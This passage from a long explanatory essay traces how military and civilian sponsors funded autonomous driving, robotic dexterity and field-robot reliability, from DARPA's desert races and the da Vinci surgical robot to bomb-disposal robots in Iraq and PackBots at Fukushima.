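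The partnership ended in 1996. Daimler-Benz wanted simple driver-assistance systems, which it could hope to sell. Dickmanns wanted a vehicle that could handle many kinds of road, and joined a German–American defence project to develop one. Military vehicles in both countries used the resulting system, and a demonstration in 2001 included minor roads, open ground and ditches. Defence ministries were willing to pay for work that a car maker no longer had a reason to support.

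| Project | Main sponsors | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| ALV, 1984–88 | DARPA | 20 km/h on roads; first cross-country drive using sensors |
| First Navlabs, from 1986 | DARPA | Neural network that learned to steer |
| VaMoRs, 1984–87 | Military university, civilian research ministry, German Science Foundation | 96 km/h on an empty motorway |
| PROMETHEUS cars, 1991–94 | Car makers and civilian public funds | 130 km/h in motorway traffic |
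| German–American project, 1997–2004 | Defence ministries | Minor roads, open ground and ditches |

The first demonstration of autonomous driving on motorways would probably have come at about the same time without DARPA. Military sponsors mattered more away from good roads, where few civilian customers wanted to drive.

### Three races

In 2004, DARPA offered a prize to any team whose vehicle could cross a desert without human help. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it wanted to attract people who had never worked with the Pentagon.

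| Race | Course | Starters | Result | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004, Mojave Desert | 142 miles | 15 | None finished; the best covered about 7 miles | \$1 million, unclaimed |
| October 2005, Nevada desert | 132 miles | 23 | Five finished, four within the ten-hour limit; Stanford won in 6 hours 53 minutes | \$2 million |
| November 2007, former air base in California | About 55 miles, in traffic | 11 | Six finished, four within the six-hour limit; Carnegie Mellon won | \$2 million, \$1 million and \$500,000 |

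The vehicles improved greatly between the first two races, and DARPA attributed this largely to software. Every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically capable of finishing. Stanford's winner, Stanley, was an ordinary Volkswagen with commercial laser scanners on its roof and six computers in the boot. Its throttle and brakes already worked electronically, which made it much easier for a computer to drive. Stanley was therefore partly a case of spin-on, in which military projects adopt civilian technology.

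The desert race was made easier because DARPA gave each team the exact route two hours before the start, so the vehicles did not have to find their way. They had to stay on the track, choose a safe speed and avoid obstacles. The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, added junctions, parking and thirty cars with professional drivers. Teams received the road map two days ahead but learned which places to visit only five minutes before starting.

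Carnegie Mellon's Boss averaged about 14 miles per hour in that race and beat Stanford's Junior by about 20 minutes, according to The Engineer's *Boss wins the race*. Virginia Tech came third, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). DARPA has published conflicting accounts of the finish. Its original race page has Junior crossing the line a minute before Boss, while its later timeline has Boss arriving 19 minutes before Junior. The judges ranked the teams on running time and on how well they obeyed California's traffic rules, so the first car across the line did not necessarily win.

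DARPA spent very little for what it got. The 2005 race cost it about \$7.8 million to run, plus the \$2 million prize. Teams could not charge their expenses to government contracts, so they had to find other sponsors. Stanford's sponsors included Volkswagen, a venture capital firm and the drinks company Red Bull. The semi-final teams had more than 1,000 members, many of whom gave up much of their own time. For the 2007 race, DARPA also gave some teams development money, so private sponsors paid a smaller share of the cost.

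### From the races to Google

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and built it around people from the races. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, ran it. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team, joined him, as did Mike Montemerlo, who had written much of Stanford's software. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. Urmson left to co-found Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, and Jesse Levinson of the Stanford team co-founded the robotaxi company Zoox.

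A key sensor followed the same path. Team DAD, an entrant in the 2005 race, built a rotating lidar, a device that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Its 64 lasers scanned all the way round the vehicle. The car stopped after 26 miles and came twelfth. DARPA reported that the team was looking for military customers. The two brothers behind the team owned a loudspeaker company, Velodyne, which began selling the lidar to other teams. Most of the vehicles that finished in 2007 carried one, and so did Google's early cars.

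Military demand may have helped make lidar a standard sensor for autonomous cars, much as the Navy influenced which type of nuclear reactor became standard. Dickmanns's motorway cars used only cameras. American military projects had favoured laser scanners since the ALV, partly because uneven ground is hard to judge from a camera image. Waymo's robotaxis still use lidar on smooth city streets, and the company now makes its own.

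DARPA's *Grand Challenge* credits the races with creating a "mindset and research community" that made fleets of autonomous cars nearly certain. DARPA (2014) quotes its liaison to the Marine Corps, Scott Wadle, who thought the competitors' fresh ideas had led to major advances in robotic ground vehicles. As the sponsor, DARPA had an interest in praising the races, but the careers of Thrun, Urmson and Levinson support its claim about a research community. Without the races, Google would have found fewer people in 2009 who had made a complete autonomous vehicle work, and Daimler-Benz had already turned away from full autonomy. The races may well have brought autonomous driving forward by several years, though nobody has measured how many.

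Defence funding did not pay for turning race cars into taxis. The taxis had to handle rare events, such as a person in a wheelchair chasing a duck across the road, which Google's cars encountered. This took more than a decade and a great deal of money. In October 2024 alone, Waymo raised \$5.6 billion from its parent company and other investors, more than 500 times what DARPA spent on the 2005 race.

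### What the armed forces managed to buy

The case for military demand is much weaker when it comes to procurement. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their operational ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. The act referred to "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle that a soldier drove from a distance would have counted. Dyna-Vision presents the goal as one for autonomous vehicles and credits it with triggering DARPA's races. DARPA told Congress that the races supported the goal. The goal worked as a reason to fund research but failed as a plan to buy vehicles. In 2015 the Army had many small, remotely driven robots for bomb disposal but no uncrewed combat vehicles in its regular combat units.

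The Army had expected to meet the goal mainly through Future Combat Systems, a plan to replace much of its equipment with a network of new crewed vehicles, drones and ground robots. A prospective order this large should attract private investment. DARPA expected the programme's scout and convoy vehicles to use technology from the races. But Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the crewed vehicles in 2009, partly because he thought the designs ignored the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army broke up the rest of the programme and gave up the last of its large robotic vehicles in 2011. By then it had spent roughly \$18 billion.

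The programme's collapse does not prove that driverless vehicles were impossible to build, because autonomy was only one of its difficulties. The collapse shows how a large military order can make a new capability depend on many other things that could fail. A robot scout that needed the new radio network, and the new crewed vehicles it was meant to accompany, had little prospect of being used once these were gone.

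The Army tried again with the Robotic Combat Vehicle. It first converted M113 armoured personnel carriers into armed robots and tested six vehicles from industry, according to Army Technology. It planned for soldiers to control the vehicles remotely at first, and to add more autonomy later. About 15 years after DARPA's desert races, Army Technology still listed finding a route to an objective, and doing so at a useful speed, among the unsolved problems. The Army hired four companies in 2023 to build prototypes of a light version, but ended the programme in 2025 without ordering any for regular use.

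Supply trucks seemed easier to automate, since they mostly follow roads. Oshkosh, whose truck finished the 2005 race, had fitted the same technology to an Army cargo truck by January 2006. The Army and Lockheed Martin later shared the cost of demonstrating convoy trucks with nobody in the cab. Lockheed's manager told *Army Technology* that the system had handled every obstacle a real convoy would meet. If so, the technology was ready by then, but the Army had not decided to buy it.

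In June 2026 the Marine Corps signed its first contract for the production of autonomous ground vehicles, according to *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026). The contract is worth nearly \$20 million, and the vehicles will support units that defend troops against air attack. If each vehicle cost \$200,000, which is only a guess, the contract would pay for about a hundred.

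Civilian fleets were already much larger. By the end of 2025 Waymo had about 2,500 robotaxis and had provided about 14 million rides that year. In China, Baidu provided about 3 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. These services operate in cities that the companies have mapped in detail, and staff can advise a car that gets stuck. Even so, members of the public depend on them every day, whereas the American forces had no autonomous ground vehicle that they depended on daily when the Marines signed their contract.

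The military is still ahead in off-road autonomous driving. DARPA's RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) develops software for driving fast over ground with no track or detailed map. In trials in Texas in late 2023, its vehicles covered more than 150 miles with nobody aboard, at up to 30 miles per hour. In 1987, the ALV drove at about 3 miles per hour over chosen routes. Researchers from one RACER team, at the University of Washington, founded Overland AI to sell such software, mainly to the armed forces. Robotaxi companies have no reason to pay for this software, because their customers travel on roads.

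### Who paid at each stage

Civilian and military sponsors both funded the first demonstrations of autonomous driving. A Japanese civilian laboratory paid for an early car that could follow lines, and DARPA paid for the first cross-country drive. German civilian agencies paid for most of the research behind the first drive at motorway speed, in a van that the defence ministry had bought indirectly. Car makers and civilian public funds then paid for drives in traffic near Paris.

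Companies paid for the routine use of driverless vehicles. Mining firms began using driverless trucks on their own sites in 2008, and Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020. DARPA contributed by training and bringing together many of the people Google later hired.

Private investors and paying passengers have provided almost all the money for large-scale use of autonomous vehicles. The American forces do not yet use autonomous ground vehicles on a large scale. Ukraine uses large numbers of remotely driven robots, but these do not count as autonomous vehicles.

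## Why did dexterity lag when the military also paid for it?

DARPA funded robot arms and hands in many of the same years it funded driverless vehicles, yet robots that could handle unfamiliar objects progressed much more slowly. Nobody has totaled the funding for each ability, so this comparison is far from a controlled experiment, but it is a better test of the military explanation than the history of driving alone.

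### What a hand has to deal with

A hand must press on things with about the right force. Suppose a gripper holds a cup of mass $m$ between two fingers, each pressing with force $N$. If $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the surfaces grip each other, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, the cup stays up only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg.$$

To hold a 300-gram plastic cup of water between two fingers, a robot must press with about 5 newtons from each finger if the coefficient of friction, $\mu$, is 0.3. That is roughly the weight of half a litre of water. If the cup is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.1, each finger must press with about 15 newtons, and a thin cup may buckle before the force gets that high. A camera cannot measure friction, so the robot has to guess it or feel the cup start to slip.

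Each new contact also changes the mechanics. A fingertip can be clear of the object, sticking to it or sliding along it, so five fingertips have up to $3^5 = 243$ combinations, each with its own equations of motion. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes this problem in a humanoid robot in 2015. The robot's control software tended to produce sudden jumps in its commands whenever the robot gained or lost a contact. The paper also points out that extra contacts make a task mechanically easier but harder to plan.

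A robot often can't see what it is touching, because its hand blocks the camera as the fingers close and the back of the object is already hidden. Objects also vary far more than roads do, and some, such as shirts, have no fixed shape.

Training data for dexterity is also scarce. To train the steering program ALVINN, a computer only had to record how a driver turned the wheel. People who button shirts or peel potatoes leave no record of what their fingers did, so researchers have to create one.

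### Arms for reactors and factories

In 1951 Raymond Goertz of the US Atomic Energy Commission designed a mechanical arm that let a person handle radioactive material from a distance. The commission was a civilian agency that also made America's nuclear weapons, so its funding is hard to classify as civilian or military. A decade later, according to *Robotic Surgery in Urology*, George Devol and Joseph Engelberger produced the first Unimate, an industrial robot, for General Motors. The Unimate repeated a stored sequence of movements, which worked only if each part arrived in the same place every time.

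Civilian money also paid for early attempts to relax that condition. NSF's *A foundation for robotics* recounts that in the mid-1970s the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded arms that could pick a part out of a box, identify it with a camera and turn it the right way round for an assembly line. The Stanford Research Institute, now SRI International, built one of them. Grants could be small, and Robohub's *NSF’s 40-year history supporting US robotics research* (2014) puts the agency's first grant with "robot" in its title, from 1972, at \$39,300.

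NSF wanted these arms to make American factories more productive. Manufacturers have therefore had an obvious use for flexible robot hands for about fifty years, so a lack of potential customers cannot explain why the hands took so long.

Defence research money helped pay for the Utah/MIT hand, which engineers at the two universities built in the early 1980s. It had four fingers, and compressed air pulled on tendons to move them. Other laboratories used it for research, but nobody had software that could make full use of so many joints.

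### Battlefield surgery and the da Vinci

Telesurgery was the military's most successful investment in robot hands, though the military never used the result as planned. Many wounded soldiers bleed to death before they reach a surgeon, so the Army wanted surgeons at a field hospital to operate remotely, using robot hands in an armoured vehicle beside the casualty.

Philip Green's team at SRI began work on a remote surgery system in 1987. The surgeon looked at a three-dimensional image and moved the handles of real surgical instruments, and a pair of mechanical arms at another location copied the movements. Accounts differ on who paid first. SRI's *Telerobotic surgery* credits an Army contract in the 1980s, while Stanford University's *Telesurgery at SRI* reports that the civilian National Institutes of Health paid for the demonstration system and that money for a battlefield version followed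 in 1992.

*Origins of Robotic Surgery* (George, Brand and colleagues, 2018) describes what DARPA bought. At Fort Gordon in June 1993, a surgeon in a tent used a one-handed version to operate on pig intestines inside a mannequin 30 metres away. A year later the system had a second hand, and Defense Secretary William Perry, who had no surgical experience, used it to stitch and knot tissue. By 1996 it could link a surgeon to a vehicle by radio over 5 kilometres, although the vehicle was always parked during tests.

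Touch remained a problem even when a human controlled the robot. SRI's arms let surgeons feel pressure but not vibration, friction or sideways pull, and the surgeons kept breaking their stitches. They did better with the feedback turned off, judging the force by watching the tissue. Open operations took significantly longer by robot than by hand. Microsurgery and keyhole operations were faster by robot, which was more useful to civilian hospitals than for treating blast wounds.

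Intuitive Surgical licensed SRI's patents in 1995. Its engineers added a wrist to the instruments, replaced the viewer and mounted the arms on a separate cart. The Leipzig Heart Center in Germany bought the company's first da Vinci robot in late 1998, and US regulators cleared the da Vinci for general keyhole surgery in 2000. Intuitive's main rival, Computer Motion, had also started with federal money, first from NASA and then from DARPA.

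DARPA's battlefield project closed in 1999. One completed unit had gone to the military's medical university for training. A later attempt, Trauma Pod, used da Vinci arms and succeeded in a 2007 demonstration, but it stopped before the final animal trials because its command changed and it lost its funding.

Hospitals bought the da Vinci robot in large numbers. Intuitive (2026) counted 11,710 installed systems at the end of June 2026. Surgeons performed more than 3.1 million operations with the robot in 2025, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026).

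The da Vinci is a clear spin-off, and it supports the weak claim that military money brought an ability forward. George and colleagues think a system this complex usually takes about 20 years to get regulatory clearance, and the da Vinci took little more than a decade. One of them, Richard Satava, ran the DARPA programme, so he is not a neutral judge. The da Vinci leaves the hardest part of dexterity to a person, because the surgeon decides every movement.

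### Artificial arms and a cheaper hand

DARPA began a large prosthetics programme in 2006, when soldiers were returning from Iraq and Afghanistan with missing arms. It produced two advanced artificial arms, one of them from the inventor Dean Kamen's company DEKA, which US regulators cleared for sale in 2014. The programme improved motors, joints and ways of reading muscle signals, but again relied on a person's judgement. Arm amputees are also a small market, so even a successful arm could not lead to the mass production that would have made robot hands cheap.

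The Autonomous Robotic Manipulation programme, which began in 2010, tried to remove the need for a human operator. Weber (2010), in *New DARPA Project Aims to Extend the Reach of Military Robots*, quotes the programme's manager, Robert Mandelbaum, complaining that existing arms were expensive and hard to operate, "yet a two-year-old child manipulates better". DARPA wanted robots for tasks such as bomb disposal and rescuing casualties. It planned to give several teams identical arms and hands, so that any difference in results would come from the software.

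The tasks became harder over three phases. In the first, the robots had to pick up objects such as screwdrivers, rocks and grenades, staple paper, and unlock a door with a key. In the second, they had to tie a knot, pour water and take a card out of a wallet, and in the third, they had to load a mortar and clear rubble. A separate group of engineers worked on making hands that cost at most a tenth as much as those on the market. DARPA hoped that a cheap, imprecise hand could sense and correct its own errors.

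That second idea reached civilian customers. Engineers from Harvard and Yale who had worked on one of the programme's hands helped to found RightHand Robotics, which sells picking robots to warehouses. But a buyer can't necessarily get an ability by describing it. DARPA's list of tasks described the dexterity it wanted in great detail, and several of the tasks are still difficult for robots.

### Eight tasks in an hour

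The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015, used the same formula as the desert races. DARPA organised it after the Fukushima nuclear accident and modelled the tasks on disaster response. It hoped that finalists would obey commands such as "Close the valve" about as competently as a two-year-old, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google’s Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

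*The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) collects the official results and the teams' reports. Each of the 23 teams had two one-hour runs, and the better one counted. The robots had to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb four stairs. During the indoor tasks, the organizers cut the main data link for up to 30 seconds at a time so that a robot able to work alone would lose less time.

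Three teams completed all eight tasks, four completed seven and four scored nothing. The robots fell 26 times, and only one got up without help. KAIST, a South Korean university, won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, while a person who was not an athlete did the course in about two minutes.

IEEE Spectrum timed the winner's tasks from video.

| Task | Winning robot's time |
|---|---|
| Drive the vehicle | Just over 1 minute |
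| Get out | Under 4 minutes |
| Open the door and go through | Under 2 minutes |
| Turn the valve | About 3 minutes |
| Cut the wall with a drill | About 11 minutes |
| Move a plug to another socket | 13.5 minutes |
| Cross the rubble | Under 5 minutes |
| Climb the stairs | Under 7 minutes |

The robot spent more than half of the run on the drill and plug tasks, though part of the plug task's time went to standing up and pushing aside a drill it had knocked to the floor. It held the plug by the cable, probably because its hand would otherwise have hidden the plug from the operators, and it missed the socket at first. Across all teams, cutting the wall earned the fewest points.

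DARPA had also made the handling tasks easier than it first planned. The original announcement had robots breaking through a concrete panel and replacing a cooling pump. In the finals, they cut plasterboard instead of concrete and no longer had to replace a pump.

The robots relied heavily on people. An operator typically marked the valve or the drill in a picture, and the software then worked out the object's exact position and followed a plan written for that one task. Small changes could disrupt these plans. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The Robot Report counted nine people controlling the robot that came fourth. Serious operator errors also caused each of the top six teams to lose a task, lose a lot of time or have a fall.

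Vehicles improved greatly between DARPA's first two desert races, and Atkeson and colleagues expected similar progress if DARPA held more robotics challenges. DARPA did not repeat the robotics challenge, so their prediction was never properly tested.

### Learning from people's hands

The methods that have since made the most difference came mainly from civilian research. They start by creating the missing record of what hands do. A person operates a robot arm remotely, often by moving a matching pair of handles, and repeats a task dozens of times while a computer stores the camera pictures and the person's commands. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the person's commands from the pictures.

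ALVINN had learned to steer from human demonstrations in the 1980s, but accumulating errors are a bigger problem for an arm. A small mistake moves the hand to a position that never appeared in the demonstrations. The network has no example to copy there, so its next mistake is larger. One remedy is to have the network plan a short sequence of movements at a time. In the *LA4VLA* (2026) experiments, a robot has up to 800 small steps to press a button. If the network plans 25 steps at once, it makes at most 32 decisions, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

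A network trained this way can still do only the few tasks it was trained on. To address this, engineers build vision-language-action models from a network already trained on huge numbers of pictures and sentences from the internet. That network can match the word "carrot" to the look of a carrot. Engineers train it further on movements recorded from many robots, so that it can turn a picture and an instruction into commands for an arm. They usually finish by training it on a few dozen demonstrations of the exact task on the exact robot.

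Google did much of the early work. For a model it published in 2022, its staff spent 17 months collecting about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots, and in 2023 it built on a network already trained on data from the web. Physical Intelligence, a start-up with private investors, followed with π0 in 2024 and π0.5 in 2025. Robots running π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes where the company had collected no data. The US Office of Naval Research has supported university groups that helped develop these methods, but no armed force set the research agenda, and the underlying language and vision models came from companies with other products in mind.

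Results from the second half of 2026 show how uneven robot dexterity still is. The models in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) and *FreshVLA* (2026) did well at tabletop tasks, and the *FreshVLA* model did so after only 30 demonstrations of each task. *Beyond Which* (2026) separated kinds of difficulty, from picking out the right block to fitting one part into another. *HEIR* (2026) used ordinary household scenes, where published models failed badly until the researchers trained them further. *Beyond Actions* (2026) used simulated tasks that demand finer control.

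| Source | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Short one-arm tasks, such as taking a carrot out of a pot | 92.5% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Tasks for two arms | 72% |
| *FreshVLA* | Organising bowls | 86.7% |
| *FreshVLA* | Collecting toys | 73.3% |
| *Beyond Which* | Picking the right block from several | 90% |
| *Beyond Which* | Inserting one part into another | 55% |
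| *HEIR* | Picking up and placing household objects, best of three models | 68.3% |
| *Beyond Actions* | Simulated tasks for two arms | 37.3% |
| *Beyond Actions* | Simulated assembly | 9.3% |
| *Beyond Actions* | Simulated unlocking of a tablet computer | 7.3% |

Success rates fall as contact matters more, as expected from the account of friction and hidden surfaces. They also depend heavily on the test. π0.5, the model that had tidied unfamiliar homes, succeeded in only 36.7 percent of attempts in *HEIR*, even after further training.

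The high scores are less certain than they look because the tests were small. *Beyond Data Scaling* ran each task ten times, and its robot took the carrot out of the pot every time. A robot with a true success rate of 74 percent would get ten successes in ten tries about once in every twenty such tests. Long jobs are harder because a robot that succeeds at each action 92.5 percent of the time and cannot retry completes ten in a row only 46 percent of the time.

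Even so, much has changed since 2015. The teams in DARPA's finals wrote a separate plan for each task and had months to practise. A laboratory can now teach an arm a new tabletop task with 30 demonstrations, and the arm then does it without an operator.

### Too little demand, too hard, or good enough by remote control?

Stronger military demand for vehicles cannot be the main reason that driving came before dexterity. Armed forces did make bigger plans for vehicles than for robotic hands. Congress set no target for hands, and no hand programme was on the scale of Future Combat Systems. But the Army's plans for vehicles failed, and civilian money paid for the driverless vehicles that reached daily service.

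Remote control explains more of the military's behaviour. In bomb disposal, the aim is to keep the soldier away from the bomb, and a remotely operated arm does that without any autonomous skill. The Army bought many such robots. A supply truck that still needs its own remote driver, however, saves no labour, so an army had more reason to pay for autonomous driving than for autonomous manipulation. Remote control also took the place of autonomy in hospitals, where the da Vinci surgical robot succeeded by improving the surgeon's dexterity while leaving the surgeon in charge.

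The military's use of remote operators does not explain why factories also lacked dexterous robots. A manufacturer gains little from a remotely operated arm if it still has to pay the operator. Manufacturers have wanted arms that can handle loose, varied parts since the 1970s, and they had the money to pursue them, but they did not get them either. The best explanation for the lag is that dexterity is a hard technical problem, which held back civilian and military sponsors alike. This also fits the timing of the recent advance, which came once researchers had large neural networks and a practical way to record demonstrations.

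Difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Atkeson and colleagues complained after the 2015 finals that self-driving car companies were hiring every student who knew about robot perception and autonomy. They expected this to delay the rest of robotics. If they were right, civilian demand for self-driving cars slowed work on robot hands, as Brauer thinks defence projects slowed civilian computing.

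The strong claim that military demand decided the order is hard to defend here. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in 2020, and in late 2026 robots that reliably handle most household objects had still not reached daily use, so the gap is at least six years. To have decided the order, military money must have sped up driving more than it sped up dexterity, by a margin larger than that gap. DARPA's races could have had that large an effect, but DARPA also funded work that helped dexterity, and the gap is still growing.

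### Who paid for dexterity

The answer depends on whether a human operator supplies the dexterity. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for the first demonstration of remotely operated hands. The National Institutes of Health, the Army and DARPA paid for early work on surgical robots, and hospitals then paid for their routine and large-scale use. Armed forces and police bought remotely operated arms for bomb disposal.

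NSF paid for some of the first demonstrations of robot hands working without an operator, which handled parts on an assembly line. DARPA paid for harder demonstrations after 2010, and technology companies and their investors have paid for most demonstrations since 2022. Warehouse companies brought the simplest task, picking, into routine use. By early 2020 an arm from the start-up Covariant was picking thousands of kinds of electrical goods in a German warehouse, and Amazon and other warehouse operators have since paid for simple picking on a much larger scale. No customer, civilian or military, has yet brought autonomous assembly, tool use or general household handling into large-scale use.

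## What made robots reliable outside the laboratory?

A bomb-disposal robot leaves the skilled work to a soldier, but it still has to reach the bomb without breaking down. The case for the influence of military demand is strongest for this kind of reliability, because American forces bought thousands of small ground robots for Iraq and Afghanistan and used them every day. DARPA also funded walking robots in many of the same years, but the forces declined to buy them. Comparing the two shows how research funding affects reliability when no orders follow.

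### Measuring reliability

Engineers usually start with the mean time between failures, which is the number of hours a group of machines has worked divided by the number of times they failed. Availability is the share of time in which a machine is fit to use. If $F$ is the mean time between failures and $R$ is the average time out of action after each one, availability is

$$A = \frac{F}{F + R}.$$

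A robot that fails after every 24 hours of work and takes 20 hours to repair is available about 55 percent of the time. If its owner can get a replacement in four hours, availability rises to 86 percent, even though the robot fails just as often.

Both measures depend on where the robot works. Makers of factory arms claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, according to *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019). The lower figure is more than four years of continuous work, but a factory arm stands on a clean, level floor. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, a 2005 Carnegie Mellon report, proposed adjusting a mobile robot's expected time to failure for its operating conditions.

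Environmental tests try to reproduce those conditions before anyone buys the machine. The American military standard MIL-STD-810, first issued in 1962, describes laboratory tests for heat, cold, rain, humidity, blowing sand, vibration and shock. Engineers choose the severity of each test to suit where they expect the equipment to work, so the label "tested to MIL-STD-810" means little without the settings. The tests also don't show whether a robot can get over obstacles such as kerbs.

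### A breakdown every day of work

Researchers at the University of South Florida kept unusually careful records of how field robots failed in the early 2000s. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) collected 44 failures from 13 studies of robots for urban combat and for search and rescue. The robots ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on the definition of failure. Their control systems were unstable, their radios had too little range among buildings, and manufacturers had designed their tracks and arms for a narrow range of conditions.

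*Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) then covered 15 robots of seven models over three years. The average time between failures was 24 hours, and availability was 54 percent. By the formula above, each failure put a robot out of action for about 20 hours on average. The control system caused 32 percent of failures, more than any other part. But the times varied so widely that Carlson and colleagues warned against using the averages to predict how another robot would perform.

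*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) widened the comparison to ten studies and 15 models. The studies ranged from the brief search of the World Trade Center ruins to two years of regular use. These were the kinds of robots available when American forces suddenly needed them.

### The war chose remote control

Armed forces had sent remote-controlled machines into dangerous places long before then. A US Navy underwater vehicle on a cable helped recover a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966, according to *A Pictorial History of the Code 717 Unmanned Systems Group* (Everett, 2016). The British Army began using a tracked bomb-disposal robot, the Wheelbarrow, in Northern Ireland in 1972.

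DARPA's Tactical Mobile Robotics programme, which began in 1997, aimed to develop teams of small robots that could find their own way through buildings. In 1999 one robot searched an abandoned hospital in Texas for a room that might contain a biological hazard. It succeeded in five of eight trials when it had the room's approximate location, and in five of twelve when it had to find a warning sign on the wall.

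The military had paid for research on autonomy and robustness together, but when it urgently needed robots after the attacks of September 2001, it took the robust ones and left autonomy for later. Remotely operated robots went to the World Trade Center within days and to the caves of Afghanistan the following spring. Everett, who worked on the Navy's robots at the time, writes that the attacks "cut short" DARPA's plan to give intelligent behaviour to the PackBot, a tracked robot small enough for a soldier to carry.

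iRobot began developing the PackBot in a DARPA project in 1998, according to Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced*. NASA adds that the company's founders and some of its staff drew on their earlier work on planetary rovers. The PackBot's main rival was the heavier TALON, made by Foster-Miller. One TALON was blown off the roof of a vehicle into a river in Iraq, and soldiers used its controller to drive it back out.

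### Thousands of robots and a repair shop

In 2004 the Pentagon spent \$18 million on five models of small robot, including both of these, according to Route Fifty's *Robots pressed into defense duties* (2004). It began with 162 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan that year and had 1,800 in 2005. By early 2008 it had more than 5,000, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Robots Surge Onto the Battlefield*, though Varian (2008), in *Joint Robotics Repair & Fielding*, put the number at 4,300 that May. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *2,000th TALON Military Robot Deployed*, Foster-Miller's parent company delivered 1,000 TALONs between 2001 and 2007 and reported 2,000 in use 13 months later.

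A soldier drove the robot up to a suspected bomb from a few hundred metres away, watching through its camera feed. The robot could then open a car door, move the device or place an explosive charge beside it. Varian, who ran the repair operation, counted more than 25,000 missions in 2007. The robots found and cleared 15,037 bombs, and explosions or other damage destroyed 150 robots. Technicians put on bomb suits and approached on foot only where a robot couldn't cross the ground.

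Using robots on this scale produced a lot of information about how they failed. Whenever a damaged robot came back, the repair crew worked out what had broken and how a different design might have prevented it. They passed their findings to the manufacturers, along with soldiers' accounts of missions the robot could not do. In AFCEA's *Robots Take the Heat*, Master Sergeant Ted Bogosh, who managed the repair facility, said that robots had improved since the late 1990s: batteries now lasted long enough to finish a mission, most robots had a claw, and the machines coped much better with sand and water. But he credited the services' laboratories with developing them, and said that the wartime reports had not yet led to any real changes in the robots he was using.

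Magnuson's *Fearless warriors* describes five bomb-disposal specialists bluntly telling manufacturers what had gone wrong in Iraq. They liked the TALON because it was ready as soon as they arrived, while the PackBot took 90 to 120 seconds to start, a long wait when insurgents might be watching. A third robot, the Vanguard, worked on smooth surfaces but struggled on Iraqi ground, which insurgents made worse by putting rocks and lumps of concrete around their bombs. The troops' own jammers, which blocked the radio signals that set off bombs, could also interfere with the robots' controls.

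From April 2005, more than 98 percent of the robots were fit for use, according to Varian's figures. Much of the apparent improvement over the 54 percent that Carlson and colleagues had found came from the repair service, which gave a unit with a broken robot a working one within four hours. Repair crews recorded 26,375 maintenance actions in 2007, roughly one for every mission, and rebuilt 64 robots that explosions had destroyed. A technician in the U.S. Army's *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives* said his team could rebuild a robot from almost anything if they still had its serial plate. The National Research Council had found in 2002 that uncrewed systems needed many more repair technicians than crewed ones, and the Army paid for them.

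Tests of a later iRobot model, the Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle, provide better evidence that the machines themselves improved. The Army wanted it to work for 42 hours between failures that ended a mission. In 2009 it fell well short and had poor radio range, according to *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees field tests. iRobot stiffened the flippers that help the robot climb, improved the circuit boards and software, and fitted a new camera. When infantry tested it again in 2010, it averaged 178 hours between such failures, according to DOT&E's *E-IBCT SUGV*.

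If failures come at a constant rate, with an average of $F$ hours between them, the chance of working for $t$ hours without one is $e^{-t/F}$. A robot that averages 24 hours between failures has a 66 percent chance of working for ten hours without one, and a robot that averages 178 hours has a 95 percent chance. The 178-hour figure includes only failures that ended a mission, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier studies. The radio range was also still too short.

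None of this made the robots autonomous. In October 2010 the Army had roughly 3,000 small robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, and *Army building smarter robots* (Osborn, 2010) reports that their programme manager was still hoping for one that could travel between two points by itself. The wartime fleet was a mix of commercial products, which the Army kept until it had planned replacements, according to *UGS Roadmap Addendum* (2012). By 2018 it intended to replace much of the fleet with three main models, according to the U.S. Army's *How many robots does it take?*.

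### PackBots at Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and radiation made its reactor buildings too dangerous for people to explore. Within a week, iRobot donated two PackBots and two larger Warrior robots. The plant's owner, TEPCO, took about three more weeks to send them in, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*.

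In April the PackBots brought back the first video and radiation readings from inside three of the reactor buildings. World Nuclear News' *Robots investigate Fukushima reactors* gives readings of up to 57 millisieverts per hour in unit 3. At that level, a worker would have reached Japan's annual emergency limit of 250 millisieverts in less than five hours. The robots later found a spot with a level more than fifty times higher.

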